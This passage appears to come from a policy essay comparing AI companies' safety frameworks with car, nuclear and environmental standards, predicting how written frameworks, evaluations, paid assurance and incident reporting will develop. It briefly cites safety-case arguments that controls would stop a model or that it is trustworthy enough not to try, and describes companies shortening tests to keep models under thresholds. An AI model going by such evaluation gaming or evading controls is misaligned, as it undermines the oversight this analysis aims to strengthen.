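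The lack of failure rates is the weakest of these objections. ISO 26262 has none for software, and UL 4600 calls for a structured argument about self-driving cars without a failure rate. Researchers have begun to adapt such arguments to AI. Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a company could argue that its model can't cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. Sparse data can also support useful estimates. Trout reports that by the 1970s nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. For a hundred reactors, the insurers' estimate meant one incident every four years, and the government's meant one every 200. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. However, nobody has found a unit for AI models that stays as consistent over time as a reactor-year.

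Misuse is a better objection, because ISO 26262 doesn't deal with intelligent opponents. This limits what AI companies can learn from the standard's engineering methods, but it matters much less to whether companies follow their own rules. A late test or an assessor who can't refuse approval is a problem whether the danger comes from a hardware fault or deliberate misuse.

### What to expect if the causes stay as they are

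Written frameworks should continue to spread quickly, because California and the EU already require them, New York soon will, and a company can write one in a few months. By the end of 2027, nearly every company that these laws cover should have a framework with the same main headings. This prediction would be wrong if a large developer chose to pay fines instead or left those markets.

AI companies' safety practices will probably stay uneven as long as no customer, insurer or regulator checks every company in the same way. Certified ISO 14001 facilities differed in how well they followed that standard, even though all had passed an outside audit. AI companies will probably differ more, because they mostly choose their own assessors. If embedded assessors found similar practices at several companies, that would count against this prediction. A mutual insurer or a licensing regulator would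 also count against it, because either would remove the cause of the unevenness.

AI companies will be under pressure to judge their models below a threshold whenever crossing it is expensive. Carmakers have the same reason to prefer a QM rating. An AI company can do this without lying, by giving the testers a week instead of a month or by deciding that a borderline result doesn't amount to "significant" help. OpenAI's decision to place Astra at its highest level for hacking shows that companies can resist the pressure. The temptation should be greatest where crossing a threshold would stop development, and smallest where the safeguards are already in place. Outsiders could look for results that cluster just under a threshold, as the pollution readings in Gujarat did, but only if companies set numerical thresholds and let someone repeat the tests.

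Paid assurance will probably grow if laws or insurers start to demand outside evidence. CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to verify how companies manage AI risk, and AIUC already combines insurance with safety standards. Nonprofits such as METR do some of this work unpaid today, but they could hardly serve every company that needed a certificate to buy insurance. The car industry's certifiers also grew this way, and their clients chose and paid them. Unless someone other than the client appoints them, AI assessors will issue more certificates as the market grows, but not necessarily more refusals.

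Evidence about harm will come late, if at all. Catastrophes are too rare to provide useful statistics, and companies still control most records of near misses. The White House's disclosure order could help, and so could the national incident database that CSIS recommends, which is modelled on the system American pilots use to report mistakes. If companies reported incidents using common definitions, researchers could compare their records after several years. The car industry never assembled equivalent data for ISO 26262, though it had fifteen years to do so.
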